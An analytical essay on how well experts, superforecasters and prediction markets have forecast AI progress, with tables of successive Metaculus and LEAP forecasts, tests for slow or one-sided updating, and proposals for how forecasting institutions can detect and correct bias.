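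The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast. It was still below the experts' forecast, but with more than seven months left, AI had covered 84% of the rise they expected. Todd had forecast six hours and wrote in October that his forecast seemed on track.

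The experts' forecast looks reasonable as an extension of a steady trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. The new result more than doubled the horizon in under three weeks, but METR's publication dates are partly accidental, so the speed of that single jump deserves little weight.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026, Todd used LEAP's questions and other forecasts to compare the groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. In his view, company leaders were the main group to overestimate it.

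The XPT figures support his order for superforecasters and experts. The LEAP figures support it only weakly, because the two groups usually gave similar forecasts, with experts expecting more progress when they differed. On the time horizon, superforecasters expected slightly more progress than experts. The company leaders did not answer these questions, so their place in the ranking depends on how generously one reads their public remarks.

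Some of the forecasts Todd cites were closer to the outcomes than the benchmark forecasts were. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

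A review in October of forecasts for the end of the year will find underestimates but miss most overestimates, as will a list of limits that AI has passed. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue may prove too high, but nobody can confirm that before the end of December. The cases that the Forecasting Research Institute has highlighted may be skewed in the same way, but that wouldn't explain why AI reached a median forecast for 2030 within weeks.

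### Do the errors repeat?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, including those from the Metaculus tournament, the first Hypermind round, the XPT and the LEAP questions where AI has overtaken the forecast. But the Metaculus crowd's forecasts for June 2023 and most of the AI Digest forecasts for 2025 were close, and a few forecasts, such as those for SWE-bench Verified and altered images, were too high.

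Forecasters overestimated some things connected with AI, namely computing power, the number of papers and public concern. They underestimated revenue by a lot for 2025 and at least slightly for 2026, so their underestimates included a real-world effect as well as test scores.

The four rounds of underestimates may reflect only two or three separate surprises, because some rounds shared a cause. Hypermind and the XPT both used MATH and MMLU, so the same improvement in language models made both sets of forecasts too low. Olympiad gold, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all became easier once companies trained models to reason at length. If progress were equally likely to be faster or slower than expected each time, three underestimates in a row would happen one time in eight. The size of the errors is better evidence of bias than their number, especially for the superforecasters.

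There is some evidence that individual forecasters can learn from these mistakes, but the good forecasts for 2025 probably don't mean that forecasters in general had. Steinhardt was close in 2023 after being surprised in 2022, and Todd says that his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025. But if forecasters in general had learned, the LEAP panel should have done at least as well as AI Digest's respondents, since it started later. In the winter of 2024–25, those respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than six months later, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The two surveys may have had different rules about which scores counted, but that is unlikely to explain why the later group expected less progress in more time.

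A difference between the crowds explains this better. AI Digest recruited people who already followed its newsletter or its posts about AI, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. What mattered was probably how closely they followed the field and not how soon they expected HLMI. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. (Nine in ten respondents expected it by 2040, so the survey can't show how a real skeptic would have done.)

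The AI Digest respondents were lucky with the timing too. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath. People who had answered before the announcement gave a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 had passed their forecast a year early, and the forecast turned out to be at least 17 points too low. If AI Digest had closed the survey a few weeks sooner, its best-known success would have been another large underestimate. Forecasts for RE-Bench also rose after the announcement.

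So the 2025 result is due more to who answered, and when, than to any general learning. AI Digest also collected forecasts for 2026, which will be a better test when they resolve on 31 December. If a similar crowd does well again without a major announcement halfway through the survey, luck will be a much less likely explanation.

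## Successive forecasts of the same question

Tournament scores show how far forecasters missed. Checking whether they also correct themselves too slowly requires several forecasts of the same question, with the same deadline and criteria. Few AI questions have such a record, and most that do are on Metaculus.

### LEAP's question about 2040

In mid-2025 LEAP asked its panelists how large AI's impact on society would be in 2040, and in April and May 2026 it asked them again, the first time it had repeated a question. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist gave a probability for every level, from which an expected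 level can be calculated.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who had answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters, so new respondents can't explain the change. Because the target year is fixed and the figures are means, the martingale rule implies that an unbiased panel would have expected its average to stay the same.

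The panel's forecast rose, but a single revision cannot show serial bias, because Nordhaus's test needs at least two revisions to compare. Testing the revision against forecast errors has to wait until 2040. Having many panelists doesn't help much, because they all followed the same nine months of AI news. If that news was more impressive than anyone could reasonably have expected, an unbiased panel would have raised its forecast too.

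About 15% of participants (roughly 40 people) raised their answers by more than one level, and 11% (roughly 29) lowered theirs by more than one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The shift is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts choosing level 8 grew from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8.

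The superforecasters ended almost exactly where the experts had started. The direction of their move could have been guessed from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did. But one correct guess is weak evidence that superforecasters update slowly, and the public, who started lower still, hardly moved. Slow updating will be a more likely explanation if the superforecasters close most of the remaining gap the next time the question is repeated in LEAP, while the experts stay put.

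### General AI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and the post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes the criteria for both. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires an AI to converse well enough to win a silver medal in an old Turing-test contest, score 90% on Winograd-style questions, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The harder question requires an AI to hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

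The table gives the median dates. The figures for mid-2022 and July 2023 come from The Decoder.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2050 | About 2070 |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| About early 2024 | April 2026 | January 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
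| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| Early 2026 | – | About 2033 |

(The figures for mid-2022 may be a few months older than that, since other observers saw the steepest fall early in the year.)

Nordhaus's regression on the eight dates for weakly general AI gives a c of about 0.5, which would mean that half of each revision carries over into the next. But nearly all of this comes from two pairs of revisions, both of which include the one in 2022 that moved the date 14 years earlier. The result also depends on when someone recorded the forecast. The date had been drifting slowly later shortly before the 2022 drop, so monthly figures would show small revisions followed by a large one in the opposite direction, which lowers c.

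Both dates have since reversed direction and moved later. In the 27 months between July 2023 and October 2025, the date for weakly general AI moved 21 months later, so the forecast wait fell from two and a half years to two. A forecaster who thinks an event is equally likely in every month will keep moving its date later in much this way until it happens.

The probability for a fixed date supports this reading. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by 11 December 2026. Their July 2025 figures imply roughly 43% by the same date. If the monthly chance had stayed constant, seven months without such a system would have lowered the probability to 39%.

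A lot happened in AI during those seven months, but the question's criteria include tasks that developers have little reason to attempt. One trader commented on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market that opened when the Metaculus date was 18 October 2025, that they had bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for one unified system. The Metaculus date is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will train a general model on an old video game, and later dates on this question don't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

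The forecasts also don't fit together well. In about early 2024, the medians for the two questions were 57 months apart, but the median for a third question, about the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, was only 26 months. Commenters suggested that different people had answered each question and that some had not updated their forecasts. One pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians, even if every forecaster is consistent. If outdated forecasts are part of the explanation, some revisions would come from people returning to a question after a long absence, later than the news that justified the change.

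### Could forecasters have foreseen the news of 2022?

Yudkowsky's complaint that people update in predictable directions seems to fit well with the 2022 drop in the forecast date for weakly general AI. If the trend was predictable, extending it should have worked. One observer found that in forecasts made since the start of 2022, the date was moving about 16 years earlier per year, and calculated that the forecast date and the current date would coincide on 31 October 2023. No system met the criteria by then. The same data could also be read as one steep revision by the crowd early in 2022, with little trend before or after. The slow drift since mid-2023 favors that reading.

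The revision was also smaller than it looks. Suppose that in mid-2022 weakly general AI had a median arrival date of October 2042 and the same chance of arriving each year if it had not arrived already. It then had about a 19% chance of arriving by mid-2028, which forecasters had raised to roughly 50% by the end of October. A rational forecaster who starts at 19% will reach 50% at most 38% of the time, so one such rise is no sign of bias. The simultaneous fall on the harder question adds little evidence of bias, since many of the same people were reacting to the same news.

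It is harder to say whether the forecasters should have expected the news. MATH scores jumped that June by far more than even Samotsvety had expected, so if the progress was foreseeable, proven forecasters mostly failed to foresee it. This doesn't excuse them, because people with a mistaken view of a technology are also surprised by it. But it makes it more likely that they misjudged how fast language models would improve than that they were simply reluctant to update.

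### The test for slow updating

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that a Metaculus forecast about a war was falling almost every day. He suspected a technical cause. If many people predict 80% and events then make 10% reasonable, newcomers will enter 10%, but the old predictions will stay in the average and keep it too high for a while.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on all subjects. It took the publicly visible median forecast, calculated how much it changed each day, and correlated each change with the next day's. If Alexander was right, the forecast should usually have risen again the day after a rise.

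In general, the opposite happened. After a one-point rise, the forecast tended to fall the next day. The author attributed this to noise, since on a question with few forecasters, one odd prediction can shift the median and the next few shift it back. The questions with the most forecasters did show a positive correlation, which the author estimated by eye at about 0.1. At that level, a one-point rise today predicts a further rise of 0.1 points tomorrow. The effect disappeared over two days, and the author had little confidence that even the one-day result applied to any particular question.

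This is good evidence against large, fast momentum, but AI forecasters could still update too slowly for the test to detect. Suppose news justifies a rise of 20 points and the crowd closes 1% of the remaining gap each day. The first day's rise is 0.2 points, which ordinary daily changes of a point or so would hide. The correlation between one day's change and the next would be only about 0.04. Yet after 100 days the crowd would have covered only 63% of the distance. Detecting such a long delay requires measuring changes over months.

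A commenter asked whether the author had used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities. The author had used plain probabilities, and another commenter proved that this was the right choice because log-odds are not a martingale. For example, a forecaster at 10% who is equally likely to move to 5% or 15% expects no change in her probability, but her log-odds would fall on average from −2.20 to −2.34. A test of log-odds would therefore find a downward drift in an unbiased person's forecasts.

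Metaculus has also published an overall record for its AI questions. By 2023, 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about a date or quantity had resolved. Critics had called its performance on the yes-or-no questions "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset and that the crowd forecast scored 0.207 across all 64. A version of that forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme scored 0.182. On dates and quantities, the ordinary crowd forecast scored 0.096 on a comparable scale, against 0.172 for treating every value as equally likely.

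Metaculus was right about the statistics. It simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the 64 questions and found that luck alone would give a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were close calls. But a forecast of 50% on every question is easy to beat, and the comparison did not include a trend baseline. The scores are also averaged over the whole time each question was open, so a worse score could mean either that the crowd reached the right answer late or that it was badly informed.

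### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasts about famous mathematical problems come closest to showing slow revision. Since October 2024, Metaculus has asked when an AI working independently will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal.

| When forecast | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | 39% |
| July 2025 | July 2036 | 28% |
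| June 2026 | December 2035 | 26.5% |

This probability refers to a fixed date, so the martingale test can be applied to it. It fell by a third over 17 months, during which AI won Olympiad gold and disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Three months later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The proof may not meet the question's strict terms, but it makes the forecasters' growing doubt look misplaced.

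However, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had only 14 forecasters in January 2025 and 17 in June 2026. Three newcomers with late dates could account for much of the fall. A crowd of 182 did better on an easier question, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which also allowed a human solution, and put the chance at 58%.

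#### The Riemann hypothesis

Metaculus' 2021 essay *Riemann Hypothesis* gives 2067 as the median date for a resolution of the hypothesis and describes two ways to reach a similar date. The first assumes that effort on the problem grew by 2% a year from 1859, so the total by 2021 equaled about 50 years of work at the 2021 rate. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, then gives an average wait of 50 years. The median wait is 50 × ln 2, or about 35 years, which puts the median date at 2056. The second method uses all seven Millennium problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them in 21 years, which the essay converts into a rate of 2/149, or 1.34% per problem per year, and a median date of 2073.

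Both calculations assume that future effort will resemble past effort. In less than four days, OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for a total of about 880,000 hours, or over 400 human working years. An agent may accomplish much less in an hour than a mathematician, but growth of 2% a year was clearly no longer a useful assumption.

Five years later, the forecast date was much earlier but still too late. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, confirms that the central estimate on the same Metaculus question was in 2035 just days before Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading experts, had suggested 2050, which was further off than the crowd's estimate.

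By then forecasters had plenty of warning. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a new result on a related problem while trying. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof was equally likely in every year, a median of 2035 implied a chance of less than 1% for the rest of 2026. That seems too low given these results, even for someone who did not know what Alpöge was doing.

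Forecasters may still have responded to the news. In November 2025, the 21 forecasters on a different Metaculus question put the resolution of the Riemann hypothesis at December 2059. If forecasters on the main question held similar views at the time, they moved their date about 24 years earlier within a year. They may have made a large revision that was still too small, which would appear as under-reaction in the regression of errors on revisions. The move from 2067 to 2035, followed by the proof in 2026, fits that pattern, but it is a single case.

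Traders on a tiny play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, were doubtful too. At two points before Alpöge's announcement, they put the chance of a proof at 25% and 14%. Both times, more than half of that probability was for a collaboration between humans and AI, which is how the proof came about.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, updates its forecast dates every few months and gives its reasons. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

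During 2025 the dates from the group's model moved three to five years later, mainly because the group changed the model. Its members' own estimates moved less. Eli Lifland had expected a system slightly stronger than the automated coder in 2030, and by the end of 2025 he expected the automated coder itself in early 2032. In early 2026 he went back to mid-2030, while Daniel Kokotajlo moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their main reason was that METR's time horizons and the use of coding agents had grown faster than they had expected. By August their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

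These reversals are evidence against the simplest form of serial bias. Someone who saw the dates move later throughout 2025 and bet that they would move later again would have lost. But reversals don't prove that a forecaster is unbiased, since over-reaction and random guessing also produce them. One of the two large revisions came mostly from repairing a model, and the other from new evidence about AI. The model repair shows that the original dates were less certain than they seemed, but it is weak evidence of how the group reacts to news.

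The small change in August deserves a closer look, because the group had just replaced much of its method. It had relied on time horizons, but nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The new method it favors starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. The wait in months is then

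D × log₂[(U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)],

where D is the doubling time in months, U₀ is today's uplift and U₁ is the uplift at which companies could do without human programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were 5 months, 2 and 20. They give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028.

That is close to his earlier date, and he was struck that forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons all agreed, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have moved the forecast to late 2027. He used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The group acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. A forecaster who picks values this way will publish steady dates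 even when the evidence has changed, and an outsider could mistake the under-reaction for reliability.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also remain about two years apart, although the two work together and see the same evidence. Two people who learn from the same events should gradually converge, as long as neither started out certain. When a reader pointed out that they had not, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. At least one of them is probably giving the shared evidence too little weight, though their revisions don't show which.

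### Which series pass

Metaculus's yes-or-no questions pass the test for unbiased revision over a day or two. Its forecast dates for general AI don't clearly fail, because one large revision dominates the regression and the later drift is about what an unbiased forecaster would produce while general AI had yet to arrive. The mathematics questions come closest to failing. Forecasters on the Millennium question became more doubtful shortly before AI succeeded, and those on the Riemann hypothesis moved in the right direction but not far enough. The two groups are small and overlap, and the same period of progress outpaced both groups' forecasts.

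The series of forecasts for LEAP's question and the AI Futures Project's dates are too short to test whether successive revisions are correlated. If LEAP repeated one question every nine months, it would take more than 30 years to collect the about 45 pairs of revisions needed to detect a correlation of 0.3. Metaculus could get an answer much sooner by measuring monthly changes in the forecasts on all its AI questions, including those on which nothing happened.

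## The reasons forecasters gave for their forecasts

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that people expected too little, but not why. Some forecasters wrote down their reasons at the time, and a few have since tried to work out where they went wrong.

### Reasons in the AI Digest survey

Epoch AI tentatively attributes the low forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, in AI Digest's survey for 2025 to two mistakes: respondents ignored the trend in scores, and they expected AI companies not to publish high scores because these would suggest that the models could help attackers. Yet the median respondent thought OpenAI would probably raise its official rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, which would be a much more conspicuous admission of that danger than a test score.

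Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, though 22 of the 33 written reasons were vague. Revenue grew nearly fivefold. These respondents extended a trend but trusted it too much, so ignoring the trend can't explain the miss on revenue. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks.

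Forecasters also erred by focusing on half of a question. OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons would rise if a model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first was hard. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but meaningful help to someone with basic training was enough to raise the rating.

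### Slow and fast forecasters on LEAP

Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of reasons that LEAP's panelists gave for their forecasts. Those who expected rapid progress by 2030 pointed to steady gains from larger models, METR's time horizons and the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Those who expected slow progress thought that good training data or energy would run short, or that further gains would need a new kind of design. Panelists also disagreed about how much AI had progressed since ChatGPT's release. One expert saw nothing in that period that justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the progress since the release immense.

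Panelists also disagreed about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 60% by 2040. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Skeptics mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. They noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that a prize problem can take a career rather than the afternoon needed for an Olympiad problem. Some thought that current models could only apply known techniques, or that companies had little financial reason to try.

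About a year later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The optimists had picked the right problem but expected a different company to solve it. The argument about money failed, since OpenAI tried anyway. The argument about known techniques held up somewhat better, because OpenAI's agents built on two mathematicians' strategy. Many skeptics also thought a prize in 2027 was nearly ruled out regardless of what AI achieved, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding one.

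### Todd's two mistakes and the S-shaped curve

Todd gives two main reasons why his own forecasts were too low. The first is that AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a result halfway between the older trend and the newer one, and the newer one continued. If both trends were equally likely to continue, this was a sensible compromise, and the forecasts that depended on it were all too low because of the same bad luck. The second reason he gives is that he put too little weight on further acceleration. More weight would have raised his forecasts.

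His other mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as small. On a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A plain logarithm stops working near the top, since no score can double from 60%, so forecasters often use an S-shaped curve instead. The simplest is the logistic curve, on which the log-odds L rise by the same amount in each period and the score is

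p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

In the table, L starts at −3.89, a score of 2%, and rises by 0.69 at each step, which doubles the odds.

| Step | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | – |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 24.6% | 10.6 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 14.9 |
| 6 | 56.6% | 17.1 |
| 7 | 72.3% | 15.7 |
| 8 | 83.9% | 11.6 |
| 9 | 91.3% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 95.4% | 4.2 |

Someone who sees the score reach 7.5% and extends the latest gain in a straight line will expect 22% four steps later, but the curve reaches 57%. Above the middle of the curve, the same method gives forecasts that are too high. Repeating the 17-point gain of step 6 takes the forecast past 100% within three steps.

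LEAP panelists with high and low forecasts for FrontierMath both appealed to the logistic curve. The high forecasters expected gains to grow as scores approached 50%. The low forecasters said the fastest progress was already over. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and the record at the time of the survey was 19%, so this could be true only if scores would never exceed about 38%. The low forecasters may have believed that, since many thought current designs had fundamental limits, but then their argument depended on those limits rather than on the shape of the curve.

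Before Todd made his own FrontierMath forecast, the record had risen from 2% to 19% in about nine months. On the same scale, the odds had doubled three and a half times. Even at half that pace, the score would have reached about 67% by the end of 2026. He forecast 32%, which is one more doubling in 16 months. That is too low to come from taking a midpoint between two trends, but he could have reached it by reading the early rise as small.

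His caution had some basis, because nearly all of that rise came from a single model, o3. Epoch AI's reviewer made the opposite mistake, expecting FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%, and the reviewer later attributed the error partly to reading too much into o3.

Extrapolating in log-odds would have made the next forecast more accurate. If the rise between November 2024 and the end of 2025 is extended for another eight months, a straight line gives about 63%, and a logistic curve, which is a straight line in log-odds, gives 84%. The actual score was 94%, so the logistic curve's error is about two thirds smaller. Log-odds would have helped much less with the 2021 forecasts of MATH scores. Those forecasts implied that the odds would roughly double in a year, but the odds doubled almost four times.

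The log-odds scale is also least reliable at low scores, where forecasters need it most. On a test with 300 problems, scores of 1% and 2% are only three problems apart, but in log-odds that gap is as large as the one between 10% and 18%, so a few lucky answers can look like a steep trend.

### Judging difficulty by human standards

Forecasters who call a task hard may mean that it would be hard for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), using 414 problems from standardized mathematics tests. ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong, but the 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it much lower chances on the problems that people found hard. As problems got harder for people, these predictions fell about half as steeply as those of another group who predicted a human's performance, so the participants made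 some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and a person, but not enough. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar result for decisions. People's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to the choices humans made than to the model's own.

This habit would make forecasts too late for tasks that people find hard and too early for tasks they find easy. The surveys of AI researchers contain both errors, with dates that were too late for famous mathematical problems and too early for folding clothes.

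The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, found the same contrast in her own record. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored ten predictions she had made in January. By mid-August, AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad and was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics generally. She could not confirm that an AI had organized a child's birthday party for 20 guests, which she had given about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year.

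Within a single field, however, how hard a task is for people has been a good guide to how hard it is for AI. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces a statement that models progressed from problems that take the best people about six seconds to ones that take one minute, then ten, then the hundred minutes of an Olympiad problem. METR's time horizons rely on the same pattern. People also sometimes overrate machines. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports experiments in which they tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. Human difficulty probably misleads forecasters most when they compare different kinds of work, such as proofs and parties, and it doesn't help them forecast revenue.

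### Betting on no change

Most predicted geopolitical upheavals don't happen on time, so geopolitical forecasters do well to start by assuming that little will change. This habit would also have helped in the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants couldn't beat a rule of predicting no change.

Rose Hadshar summarized the arguments that the tournament's teams had written by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. One team wrote that some members projected from the last year or two, while others took a "long view" of about 75 years, in which many optimistic predictions about AI had failed. Another team thought spending on computing power could not keep growing so fast. A superforecaster who took part recalls in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that many colleagues suspected the recent progress was the same hype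 as before. Skeptics also mentioned the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people had predicted.

The superforecasters greatly overestimated carbon capture, whereas a general preference for no change would have made them cautious about that technology too. They have also substantially revised their forecasts about AI. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

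The evidence fits better with forecasters distrusting predictions about AI in particular. In 2022, one team justified its caution by citing an encyclopedia's list of past AI predictions and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. Three years later, a LEAP expert called Amodei's forecast about code a "fantastic dud". The early enthusiasts were far too optimistic, but lists of missed deadlines leave out almost all predictions that were too pessimistic, so people who learn from these lists will become too cautious.

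The teams had also considered the argument that turned out to be right, but they gave it too little weight in their forecasts. One team noted that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones faster than expected. Another warned that most of its members might be drastically underestimating the near future.

### Fashion and the choice of benchmarks

Companies put money and effort into the benchmarks they want to advertise, so scores can rise faster once a test becomes popular. Some LEAP forecasters who gave high forecasts expected this to happen with FrontierMath because mathematics is prestigious and useful in research. Progress on altered images in the 2021 contest may have been slow because of a lack of effort, though there are other possible reasons.

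Forecasters who did account for companies' focus on fashionable tasks sometimes predicted too much progress. Several respondents to the AI Digest survey pointed out that companies train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, and that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of the curve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were right and finds it puzzling that the score still fell short of the median forecast. Effort doesn't guarantee success. Cotra sees an obvious market for an AI that can plan a wedding, but no AI is close to doing it.

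Researchers may also choose benchmarks that models have only just begun to manage, so scores should normally rise steeply afterwards. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of his contest, gave the example of LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter suggested collecting many such cases to see how quickly new benchmarks usually improve. Cotra admits to a related bias in picking her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

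The MATH benchmark doesn't fit this explanation well. When Steinhardt's group released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model, and Steinhardt had worried about this himself. FrontierMath's problems were also supposed to resist AI for years. If selection does matter, forecasters have underestimated AI in general by less than their benchmark forecasts suggest. Selection could not have caused the error in their revenue forecasts, because nobody chose revenue for being easy to increase.

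### Did the reasons come first?

The LEAP panelists who drew opposite conclusions from the S-shaped curve may have settled on a number by instinct and looked for reasons afterwards. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found panelists who gave conflicting reasons for forecasts that pointed in the same direction. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

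Hindsight also makes self-criticism less reliable. Todd, Cotra and Epoch AI's author all knew the results when they explained their mistakes, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits one known miss. The 2022 teams wrote their notes before they knew the results, so the notes are better evidence of what people were thinking, even if that thinking didn't produce their forecasts.

Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and measured how the participant's prediction for another changed, so they didn't have to rely on what people said about themselves. A failure lowered the prediction more when the failed problem was easy for people. How hard a problem was for people therefore influenced these predictions, but the participants were judging an existing chatbot, not forecasting future ones. A similar experiment could test AI forecasters by showing half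 of them past scores as percentages and the other half the same scores as log-odds. If Todd's diagnosis applies to other people, the log-odds group should forecast faster progress when scores are still low.

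## How a forecasting institution can detect and correct one-sided revisions

An institution can correct a bias without knowing its cause, provided the bias is stable and somebody has kept the right records. The work has to happen in a certain order:

1. Fix the wording of each question and the version of the benchmark that will settle it.
2. Put the same question to the same people at regular intervals.
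3. Log each answer beside a trend baseline calculated on the same day.
4. When a question resolves, record where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution.
5. Test these records for one-sided error on dates chosen in advance.
6. If the test finds one, publish a corrected forecast next to the original.
7. Check the correction on questions that played no part in fitting it.

Sarma and colleagues say a forecasting institution should be independent of the companies whose progress it forecasts. They also think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

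### When a benchmark changes

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a long record has to span more than one version of a test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones from public data, but became an audit of the data because they could not support the forecast. The audit covers 62 AI systems through 12 August 2026.

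METR has published two versions of its time-horizon measure, and seven systems have scores on both. Costa compared the logarithms of the scores and found a slope of about 1.2, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicted that the horizon would double three times on the old version, reaching eight times its starting length. On the new version, it would have grown about 12-fold. An institution that didn't notice the change of version would judge her forecast a third too low and correct for a bias she didn't have.

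Seven systems are too few to measure this effect precisely. The 95% range for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the growth in the example could be anywhere from 8 to 18 times. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems with scores on both versions. An institution can gather these scores by running a fixed set of older models on every new version of a test. Models with downloadable weights are best for this because their developers can't withdraw them later.

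The choice of scale also affects the result. Six systems had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope between their scores on the two tests was close to 1 in log-odds, as it would be if the harder test lowered every system's log-odds by the same amount, but it was 1.3 in percentages. An institution should therefore choose its scale before it sees any errors, or it may end up with the one that makes its forecasters look better.

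Costa wants six things to accompany every dated forecast:

- a precise target;
- the benchmark version and its link to earlier versions;
- the exact model, tools, grading method and computing budget;
- the data that connect the trend to the target, including what is missing;
- the extent to which the sources depend on one another;
- a frozen plan for checking the forecast later.

Question writers can easily overlook the computing budget. A larger budget raised o3's score on the ARC puzzles by 12 points, so a question that doesn't specify the budget can have two right answers.

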